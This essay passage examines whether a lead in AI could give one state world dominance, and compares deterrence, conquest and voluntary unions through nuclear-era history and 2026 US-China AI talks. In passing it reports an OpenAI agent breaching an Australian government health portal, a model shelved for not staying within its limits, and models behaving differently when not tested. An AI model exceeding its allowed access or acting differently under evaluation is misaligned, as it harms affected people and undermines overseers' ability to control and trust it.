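A state with brilliant designs for weapons still has to build them. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University who contributed to the Kreps and colleagues volume, notes that a state needs factories, supply chains and trained units to turn a design for a drone swarm into a working weapon. Each of these involves thousands of decisions by people who often want different things. Ukraine, fighting for its survival, took three years to increase its production of small drones from a few thousand a year to three million. If robots could build the factories, a leader might move much faster, but six months would still be very little time. Cyberweapons are the main exception, since a state can use them as soon as it has written them.

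A leader could instead wait until its economy had outgrown everyone else's. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. That seems too high. On these figures, Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent. This would still be an extraordinary advantage, but Britain's growth did not lead it to conquer the other great powers. It came to rule about a quarter of the world's land, but Germany and the United States copied its methods and caught up.

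Nuclear weapons make wealth even less decisive. Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population, but its nuclear weapons protect it quite well from invasion. AI seems unlikely to soon give any state a reliable disarming strike or missile shield against another great power.

Assadi raises the possibility that if every country could block nuclear missiles, the state with the best conventional forces might be able to conquer the world. These defences would protect cities from nuclear attack, but weak states could no longer rely on nuclear weapons to deter strong ones.

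### Would rivals submit?

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker. A confrontation between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. A government about to lose its country has almost everything at stake, while the attacker can call off the attack. An attacker would usually be foolish to risk five of its own cities for the chance to rule another country.

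Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its rivals in every other kind of conflict, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome those weapons too, and could dictate terms to everyone. Subnuclear dominance might be enough to subdue many of the more than 180 countries that have no nuclear weapons. But some of them have nuclear allies, and Deudney notes that many could build their own bombs with reasonable effort. A conqueror that took one country after another would give the rest an urgent reason to build them.

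A state that won the war would still have to govern the people it conquered. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then spent more than eight years in Iraq. Military planners often assume that an occupier facing resistance needs about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For China's 1.4 billion people, that would mean 28 million, about twenty times the number of Americans on active military duty. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could greatly reduce this number, so AI might change occupation more than it changes conquest.

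A sufficiently powerful AI might get around all of these obstacles, for example by manipulating a rival's leaders. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that nobody can plan for an AI that can do anything physics allows, and that racing to build one would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. The sensible policy would be to stop everyone from building it. He also suggests that AI would have some limits. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, no AI can know the route before the general gives the order.

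These are good reasons to doubt that a modest lead would be decisive. They are less persuasive when the lead equals decades of research, since people in 1900 could not have listed the weapons of 1950.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States has already had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. During those four years, the American economy was also about three times the size of the Soviet economy.

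James Burnham, an American political theorist, wanted his country to use this advantage. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he argued that the world could not survive for long if rival powers had atomic weapons, so a single authority had to control them. He thought the Soviet Union would never accept such an authority voluntarily, which left a choice between a Soviet empire and an American one. The American empire would need decisive power over every country, but it would not have to annex them all.

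Bertrand Russell reached a similar conclusion despite a very different political outlook. Hendrycks and colleagues say he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, which is a little misleading because he mainly proposed a threat. In 1946 he wanted the Western powers to form an alliance that any country could join, and to press the Soviet Union to join it. He thought Stalin would probably give in, but was prepared to accept a war if Stalin refused. Others hoped to avoid coercion. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that Albert Einstein was among those who called for an immediate world state to prevent a third world war.

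The American government never tried Burnham's plan, partly because its monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs at the end of 1946 and about fifty at the end of 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and still won, and the committee estimated that the attack would not make it surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

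America had also sent most of its soldiers home, shrinking its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, far too few to occupy the Soviet Union. Many officials thought a surprise attack would be morally repugnant, and a major policy review in 1950 rejected the idea on moral and practical grounds. The government also believed it had more time. American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, but Soviet scientists, with help from spies, had one in 1949.

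A monopoly on a new technology therefore does not by itself give a state a decisive strategic advantage. The leader also needs enough weapons, ways to deliver them and a plan for governing afterwards, and its monopoly may end before it has all three. The episode is weaker evidence that a leader would choose restraint, since Truman had good military reasons not to attack. Eisenhower's decision is more reassuring. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many, but his government also discussed preventive war and rejected it, though by then Soviet bombs could have destroyed cities in Europe.

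American leaders in those years also needed the cooperation of aircrews, generals, allies and voters. A leader whose weapons flew themselves would need fewer people to cooperate, so fewer people could restrain him.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a less violent way to use a lead in AI. Democracies would form a coalition, gain a clear advantage, and deny rivals the chips they need to catch up. The coalition would use its military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until nearly all of them found it better to join than to resist. In January 2025 he wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" if AI systems helped make better AI systems.

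He later set limits on how democracies should use their advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports on his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He warns that autocracies could use swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda to oppress their citizens. The Decoder adds that he would use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He worries that autonomous weapons could put too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people use an army without anyone else's consent.

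Amodei's plan differs from Burnham's because it relies mainly on offers and pressure rather than war. The Chinese government may not find this reassuring, since the coalition would seek military superiority, restrict China's technology and try to weaken its political system, and China could not be sure it would stop there. Coalition members would also have concerns. If one country made most of the models and controlled most of the weapons, its partners would depend on its goodwill much as its enemies did.

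The plan also requires speed, which Amodei now considers dangerous. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he thought democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whether or not other companies did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

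A country that is six months ahead can spend six months on safety without falling behind. After that, it has to give up its lead, accept more risk, or persuade its rival to slow down too. But a rival has little reason to slow down if it thinks the leader intends to dominate it.

Contributors to the Kreps and colleagues volume disagree about whether slowing AI progress would help. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that fierce competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as models improve. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, and argues that faster and more open progress could shorten it. Open progress would probably reduce the misunderstandings she fears. But states racing for a military advantage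 have strong reasons to hide what they are doing, so in practice progress might become faster without becoming more open.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will stop each other from gaining a strategic monopoly, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country is about to build superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether it succeeds or loses control of it, so they will sabotage the project first. A government that expects this sabotage has little reason to start the project.

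Rivals could begin by spying on the laboratory, then secretly tamper with its data, chips or models so that training produced disappointing results. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government could put its data centre underground, though spies and hackers might still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars.

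Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the kind of national project Aschenbrenner proposes. They argue that a giant compound in the American desert would be visible from space and easy to attack, and that many of its best scientists would be Chinese citizens. They also worry about how much risk officials would take to win a race for superintelligence. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that a chance of more than three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing to build superintelligence might accept a chance of more than one in ten of losing control.

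Sabotage is a less clear deterrent than nuclear retaliation because it is harder to know when to carry it out. A state hit by a nuclear weapon knows that the time to respond has come. AI progress is gradual, and a rival has to act before the danger arrives. Claude's reported share of Anthropic's research rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and nobody can say which percentage would justify attacking a data centre. A rival may wait until it is too late to stop the danger, or attack too soon and start a war over an ordinary commercial product.

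Mueller stresses that governments act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, which may be wrong. He adds that sabotage can be hard to trace, which makes threats of punishment less effective, and that some kinds require so few resources that a state might try them even with little chance of success. If so, constant low-level sabotage seems more likely than a stable standoff. The leading state may also have the best AI hackers, and could use them to cripple its rivals' projects while protecting its own, so sabotage would help create a monopoly. And if Fearon is right that AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, a state that bombed a data centre would risk nuclear war to stop a conquest that deterrence would already prevent.

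Clear rules could reduce some of these dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also mention a joint off-switch. Brundage draws an important distinction between attacking on suspicion and enforcing a published safety standard that someone has broken. These measures look more like Deudney's mutual restraint than like deterrence, and they would make the proposal much safer. But they require rivals to cooperate, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues present sabotage as a deterrent that works without long treaty negotiations.

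### A ruler without rivals

A state that unified the world would, by definition, end anarchy between states. But Deudney thinks an unchecked ruler can be as dangerous as anarchy, and this ruler would have all the weapons that states once held against each other.

People under a national tyranny can sometimes escape or resist. In 1989 thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary, and in October the police in Leipzig held back from firing on a huge crowd of demonstrators. Both events helped bring down the government. Under a world ruler there would be no other country to flee to, and machines policing the streets might fire on a crowd when human police would not.

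Death has also ended many tyrannies, or at least brought in rulers with different ideas. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, and that people could restore an earlier version if their goals began to drift. A ruler could therefore leave his government to machines that would follow his wishes indefinitely. Even a democracy that won the race and conquered the world could then lose its own freedom to whoever controlled its army. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could build an AI workforce loyal to one person.

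The conquering state might not be able to control its AI. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. A government that used a much more powerful system to defeat every other army would have nobody left to help it if the system stopped obeying.

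World rule might not last. The Mongol Empire was the largest connected land empire in history, and it broke into rival states after its ruler died in 1259. If a world state split similarly, each part would inherit some of its weapons, and anarchy would return during a civil war. A world ruler would therefore have to accept some risk of collapse or suppress everyone who might cause one.

### When one ruler might be the lesser danger

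The case for accepting a world ruler is strongest if many small groups could use AI to build weapons that kill billions of people, and neither threats nor defences could stop them. A government with power everywhere might then be the only way to keep the technology from them. It would have to act early, because the more widely the technology spread, the more intrusive the policing would have to be.

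The choice between a world ruler and anarchy depends on how likely anarchy is to lead to a catastrophic attack. Stalin's government killed perhaps nine million people, including victims of famines it caused, out of a population of about 170 million over roughly 25 years. By a rough calculation, a world ruler who killed at the same rate would kill about 17 million people a year. If anarchy carried a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that killed half of humanity, it would cause an average of about 40 million deaths a year, so even a ruler as murderous as Stalin would be less dangerous. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the average would be about 4 million, and anarchy would be much safer than such a ruler.

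The calculation leaves out the people who would die in the conquest and the freedom that everyone else would lose. It also assumes the worst about the ruler. A kinder one might kill nobody. AI could also make the world so rich that a ruler who cared only slightly about ordinary people could keep them in comfort with a small share of its wealth, though they would have no way to make the ruler do so.

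Another reason to want a world government, according to Assadi, is that competition can push everyone towards a future nobody chose. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people on the same land, so they won most of the fights over territory and farming spread. Similarly, states might hand more and more decisions to machines because their rivals had. A world government could forbid this, but Assadi thinks close coordination between states could also prevent it, as could defences strong enough to let each society ignore its competitors.

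For now, the evidence does not support the premise that attackers will overwhelm every defence. Even with engineered diseases, the most worrying case, governments could greatly reduce the danger by controlling a limited set of laboratories, materials and AI models. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while they were each other's main enemy. Fearon thinks the leading AI powers may find a similar common interest in controlling biological and chemical engineering.

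If such controls proved too weak, the world might need a stronger authority over dangerous technologies. That need would not justify giving the authority to whichever state was ahead in AI, or extending it to everything else. A state that had defeated all its rivals could promise to use its power only against people building plagues, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

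## Could states form a union by consent?

States could also unite voluntarily. Each member would then keep some power over the others, unlike a conqueror's subjects. Deudney favours this route, though he wants something much looser than a world state.

### A union without a central arsenal

In the early fourteenth century, the Italian poet Dante argued that one monarch should own the whole earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, he reasoned that a ruler who already possessed everything would want nothing more and could keep lesser kings at peace.

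Most people who wanted a world government after 1945 hoped to make it accountable. The Chicago Committee to Draft a World Constitution proposed a liberal democratic state covering the planet. More cautious federalists wanted a world state whose only power was a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But even that state would need a central arsenal, and whoever controlled it could threaten everyone else.

Deudney wants a union with no central arsenal. Its constitution would forbid members to keep nuclear weapons deployed, and ideally its own institutions would have almost no capacity for violence. States would build the union through progressively deeper arms control, so they would never have to hand their weapons to a new government and then work out how to restrain it. He argues that if nuclear weapons have made states fragile, they need something like a structure that protects them from one another,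 rather than a larger state.

Members would share control over any use of force. Luis Cabrera's 2016 interview with Deudney describes a measure from *Bounding Power* that would give a global agency part of the launch codes, to release only under agreed conditions. The state would hold the rest, so the agency could block a launch but couldn't order one, which is what Deudney means by authority without a ruler.

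The union would also be confederal, which for Deudney means that members have an explicit right to leave. States are more likely to join a union they can leave, but a state that leaves an arms control union is free to rearm. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

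### Four kinds of nuclear measure

Deudney groups the union's rules into four clusters. The first covers the material used to make bombs. States would inventory all of it, stop producing plutonium and enrich less uranium. They would then dismantle their deployed weapons, but each could keep some ability to rebuild them at isolated, heavily fortified sites. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor each other's. A government that wanted to use a nuclear weapon would first have to assemble one, so no false alarm could lead to a launch within minutes.

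Stored weapons are easier to destroy than weapons at sea, so Deudney wants air and missile defences around the sites. The strategist Thomas Schelling raised a different problem in 2009. He thought that governments in a world without nuclear weapons would keep plans to rebuild them quickly, and that in a crisis each would fear that a rival would finish first.

The danger of that race would depend on how quickly inspectors notice it. Suppose two rivals can each rebuild ten warheads a week. If inspectors discover within two days that one has started, it will have a lead of about three warheads when the other begins. If they take three months, the lead will be almost 130, which might be enough to win a war.

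The second cluster slows the invention of new weapons. States would ban some tests, and for others they would either publish the results or conduct the tests jointly with all other states. They would also open their weapons laboratories, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950. Deudney's model is the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity on the continent and lets members inspect each other's bases.

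The third cluster would require more than one person or institution to agree to any use of nuclear weapons, and every member would write this rule into its own constitution. Leaders who broke the rules would face criminal charges as individuals, in courts with jurisdiction everywhere.

The fourth is education and ceremony, which Deudney thinks people need because nuclear weapons are out of sight and easy to forget. Schools in every member state would teach what the weapons do, and leaders would take oaths to the union. He also suggests that members might occasionally set off a nuclear weapon somewhere remote, with the people responsible for such weapons sitting as close as safety allows. States without nuclear weapons could start on these measures immediately and press the others to join.

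### From warheads to chips

Deudney designed these measures for nuclear weapons. The table applies some of them, and his interest in abolishing ballistic missiles, to AI. The AI measures are inferences from his design.

| Nuclear measure | AI counterpart | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Count fissile material and stop making more | Register advanced chips and limit how many one project can use | Chips have far more civilian uses than plutonium, and running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it |
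| Limit or abolish ballistic missiles | Ban fast autonomous attacks, and require a delay before a person can approve one | Building a missile takes years, but a software update can remove a delay in minutes |
| Open laboratories and hold joint tests | Test powerful models jointly before anyone uses them | The tests may teach rivals how to build the same thing, and a model may behave differently when it is not being tested |
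| Require several authorities to approve a launch | Require several authorities to approve the largest training runs and any military use of the results | A warhead stays where it is while officials argue, but someone could copy a model and run it elsewhere |

Verification is the biggest difference. Inspectors can detect plutonium by its radiation. They could also count the chips in a large data centre, but that wouldn't show what the chips are computing. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let a state prove it is keeping an agreement without revealing anything else, though current methods are far too slow for the largest models.

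Slow detection could be even more dangerous with AI than with warheads. If inspectors took six months to find a secret project that used AI to speed up its research tenfold, the project could already be more than four years ahead. Even honest states might hesitate to join an agreement that left them so exposed.

The rules for using force are easier to transfer than the limits on technology. A government can require two officials to approve a cyberattack on a power grid even if no one has counted the world's chips. Such a rule would be hard for outsiders to check, but it would still protect the government that adopted it from its own mistakes.

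### The American states, 1787 to 1861

Deudney's main example of a republican union is the United States between the drafting of its Constitution in 1787 and the Civil War. The thirteen states had fought Britain together and then formed a loose confederation, whose Congress could ask them for money but could not tax anyone. By one count, a request for $3.8 million in 1786 brought in $663. Assadi says it is unclear whether America in those years was one state or many.

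The Constitution created a federal government that could tax people directly but had little military power. In 1860 the regular army had about 16,000 soldiers for a population of 31 million. Most other armed men belonged to state militias. The states could not keep professional armies in peacetime unless Congress agreed, and they could not make treaties with foreign powers at all. As a result, neither level of government could easily impose its will on the other by force.

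The American states united partly out of fear. Britain still held forts on their territory, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to their trade. Alexander Hamilton, one of the Constitution's leading advocates, warned that if the states separated, they would fight each other as European countries did. He thought they would then need large standing armies, which could threaten their citizens' liberty.

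The states also had advantages that today's rivals lack. They had similar governments and had recently won a war together, and most of their leaders spoke the same language. No state could destroy another in an afternoon, so a mistake about a neighbour's intentions would not have been fatal.

Even so, consent was not always free. Rhode Island refused to join until May 1790, when its convention voted 34 to 32 in favor after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with the state. The country's hundreds of thousands of enslaved people had no say.

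The union eventually broke apart over slavery. Each new state in the West could upset the balance between slave states and free states in the Senate, so expansion kept reopening the dispute. The Constitution had no rule on whether a state could leave. Eleven tried to in 1860 and 1861, and about 700,000 people died in the war that followed.

The union had kept the peace between its members for about seventy years, which is good evidence that mutual restraint can work without a powerful central army, but weaker evidence that people in such a union are secure. By 1860 about four million Americans were enslaved, and their owners could legally whip them. By Deudney's definition of security, millions of the union's inhabitants were insecure long before the war.

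A right to leave might have prevented the American Civil War, but probably by leaving slavery in place. Similarly, an arms control union that granted this right would have to let members leave and rearm. Britain left the European Union peacefully in 2020, but none of the other members feared that it would attack them afterwards.

Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, uses western Europe as a more recent example of union by consent. In 1950 its countries had just fought another terrible war after centuries of rivalry. By the time they signed the Maastricht Treaty four decades later, war between them had become about as likely as war between the United States and Canada. They began by putting coal and steel, which their armies depended on, under a shared authority. This is probably the best precedent for sharing control of chips.

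But western Europe had help. Germany had lost the war, American troops were stationed across the region, and the governments there all feared the Soviet Union. Neither the United States nor China has defeated the other, and no stronger ally protects them both.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of the bomb. A committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal thought inspectors could not police national nuclear industries. It recommended that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. Inspectors would then not have to guess what a plant was for, because any such plant outside the authority's control would be a violation.

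The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants among different countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs and would have perhaps a year's warning before the first had a usable arsenal. States could distribute large data centres in the same way, but a year's warning would be hard to achieve because a government could use a seized data centre immediately.

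Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first and controls agreed afterwards.

Each government's position made sense if it distrusted the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage in return for a promise. In July, during the talks, the American navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. A United Nations commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

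Small reciprocal steps can reduce this problem, because neither side has to give up everything first. If each side destroys ten bombs at a time, the side that moves first risks only ten. But this works only if both sides have something comparable to give up, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1946. China is much closer to the United States in AI now than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons then.

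### Would AI give states a reason to unite?

In 1787 the American states feared outsiders as well as each other. In 1946 each superpower mainly feared the other, the country it would have had to trust. AI so far looks more like the 1946 case, since many American and Chinese officials see it mainly as a way to get ahead.

But AI may also supply something like the common enemy that Deudney thinks the planet lacks. An AI that had escaped human control could threaten several governments at once, and none of them could bargain on its behalf. The early stages might look like the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, according to the Australian government (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

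These incidents have not yet created a common enemy, because they came from an American company. Other countries can blame the US government, which can treat the incidents as a problem for its own regulators. Governments might see a system that nobody could switch off as a common enemy, but by then a union might be too late to help. Deudney no longer expects a nuclear attack to shock governments into uniting, and an AI disaster might similarly lead each government to race for better AI to protect itself.

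AI could help a little with trust. Assadi suggests that AI assistants might help leaders work through complicated negotiations and understand the likely consequences of their choices. He thinks Germany, Russia and Austria might not have gone to war in 1914 if their leaders had known they were starting a total war. Better advice wouldn't solve the harder problem, though, because a government that understands its rival perfectly may still be unable to bind its successors to a promise.

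### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi made the dialogue more formal when they met in Washington later that month, agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese news agency Xinhua's announcement, *Urgent* (2026), calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

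Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, mentioned possible topics for the US-China dialogue, including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

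The incident channel needs more work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. A quick message could stop the country that was hit from retaliating against an attack nobody ordered.

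Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported, more vaguely, that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks they had planned for November.

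If both governments wrote Bessent's version into binding rules, it would resemble Deudney's third cluster. For now it is one official's account of a conversation. It doesn't say what counts as a major military action, and neither side has offered the other any way to check compliance.

Other policies are moving away from union. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. In Deudney's terms this is asymmetrical binding, because the United States limits China's access to chips without accepting any limit on its own access.

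The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called in October for the two countries to discuss global rules, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role. Trump told an economic summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed, and would not allow, any global regulation that could restrain superintelligence, Interfax-Ukraine reports. China gives up less by supporting global rules, since they would mostly constrain the country in the lead.

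VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, who thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. That seems right for 2026. The dialogue is worth having because it could prevent a misunderstanding, but it gives neither government any authority over the other.

### Draft treaties and a joint laboratory

Campaigners and researchers have proposed much more. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, published a draft international agreement. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips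 and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

Like Deudney's union, the draft binds the strongest members as well as the weakest, and no central body may build what everyone else has given up. But members could sabotage or bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply, so states outside the agreement would be subject to it without having consented. This is a much harsher threat than the trade embargo Rhode Island faced for staying out of the United States.

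In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed instead that member states develop advanced AI in a single, jointly run laboratory and ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race between countries, and everyone could share the benefits.

The laboratory would also recreate the central arsenal that Deudney wants to avoid. If it built a system powerful enough to dominate the world, its directors or host country could use that system against the other members. Members could reduce this danger by dividing control, for example by requiring several governments to approve each training run. A joint laboratory for testing models, or for research on keeping them under control, would be safer because nobody could conquer the world with its results.

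Neither the American nor the Chinese government supports either proposal. The draft agreement is closer than the joint laboratory to Deudney's design, but much further from what Washington will currently accept.

### Does a union need a world community?

Hans Morgenthau thought that a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt about the world as they now feel about their nations. In *Politics Among Nations* he wrote that "a world community must antedate a world state". On his account, the people of the thirteen American states were already one people before the Constitution gave them a government.

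Events after 1787 partly support Deudney against this view. The union's institutions worked for seventy years without a strong national community, while many Americans still felt more loyal to their own state than to the country. But the institutions failed in the worst crisis. In 1861, Robert E. Lee turned down command of the main Union army because he would not fight against Virginia, and many other officers made similar choices.

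Deudney can also reply that his union would require much less of people than a world state would. It would not tax anyone or send soldiers to die, so its members might need only a shared fear of nuclear weapons. His fourth cluster of measures is meant to strengthen that fear. Schools and ceremonies helped turn peasants into French citizens in the nineteenth century, though this took several generations and a government that could make children attend school.

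The political theorist William Scheuerman shares Deudney's wish for global reform, but he doubts that reformers can do without the powers of a state, because someone must be able to enforce rules against the strong. He also questions how well a theory modelled on the American founding suits the rest of the world. In the title of a 2010 article, he asks whether Deudney's position is "One-World or America First".

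Rules sometimes work without a central enforcer. Assadi describes the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which in the 1970s divided its waters into numbered places. Each licensed boat drew a place by lot and moved to the next one every day. The fishers enforced the system themselves, since anyone who took someone else's place was cheating a neighbour who would notice. This is close to what Deudney means by mutual restraint.

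The comparison also supports Scheuerman's worry. A fisherman can see another boat in his place, but a state may not detect a hidden data centre. Being cheated could also cause a state to lose its independence, whereas a fisherman loses a day's catch. A union to control AI would therefore need better monitoring than Alanya did, and probably some agreed punishment that members could carry out together.

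### How would they get there?

Takashi Inoguchi, a Japanese political scientist, complained in a 2008 review of Deudney's *Bounding Power* that the book does not explain how the world would reach the government Deudney wants. He asked who would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons, and how, without the violence or hierarchy that the theory aims to prevent. He also pointed out that many non-Western countries have republican traditions of their own, which Deudney plays down.

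Deudney's best answer is his later account of the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 with advisers who believed that nuclear weapons had given all humanity a common interest, more important than the struggle between classes. Some of them had learned ideas about arms control from Western physicists at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met. Ronald Reagan had opposed nuclear weapons since the 1940s, despite his reputation as a hardline anti-communist. In 1986 the two leaders nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons.

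So leaders of armed rivals can decide that their weapons are a greater danger than the rival state. But this required two unusual men to hold office at the same time, and their successors let most of the resulting treaties lapse. The case shows that Deudney's path is possible, but gives little reason to expect states to take it.

Bess argues that small, deliberate changes accumulate like compound interest, and that by 2150 people may take for granted a United Nations far stronger than today's. He may be right about nuclear weapons and the climate, but his timetable is harder to apply to AI, because the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling every few months. For the next decade or so, states will probably have to rely on narrow agreements, such as rules for approving attacks and reporting accidents.

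Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that states will eventually form a world state whether or not anyone plans it. He says that individuals and groups struggle to be recognised as equals, and that anarchy makes weapons and wars steadily more destructive. In his view, any arrangement that leaves some people unrecognised is unstable because they keep fighting, so the only stable end point is a state with a worldwide monopoly on legitimate organised violence. He guessed that reaching it would take one or two centuries.

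AI could help or hinder the process Wendt describes. If cheap weapons let small groups hurt large states, those states would have more reason to listen to those groups. But a government whose machines could watch and police everyone might never have to recognise anybody. An unequal world could then be stable, which Wendt's argument rules out.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little is beyond human choice, and that Wendt, as a constructivist, should know this. The objection is strongest for weapons, because a process that works by making wars more destructive could end in a war that leaves nobody able to form a world state.

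Wendt and Deudney agree that more destructive weapons create pressure for some worldwide authority. Deudney thinks people may fail to respond to that pressure in time, and the record since 1946 mostly supports him. Governments have repeatedly agreed to limit particular weapons, and allies have sometimes shared control of them. From 1958 to 1963, for example, neither Britain nor the United States could launch the American Thor missiles based in Britain without the other's agreement. But no nuclear state has given a rival a share in the decision to use its weapons.
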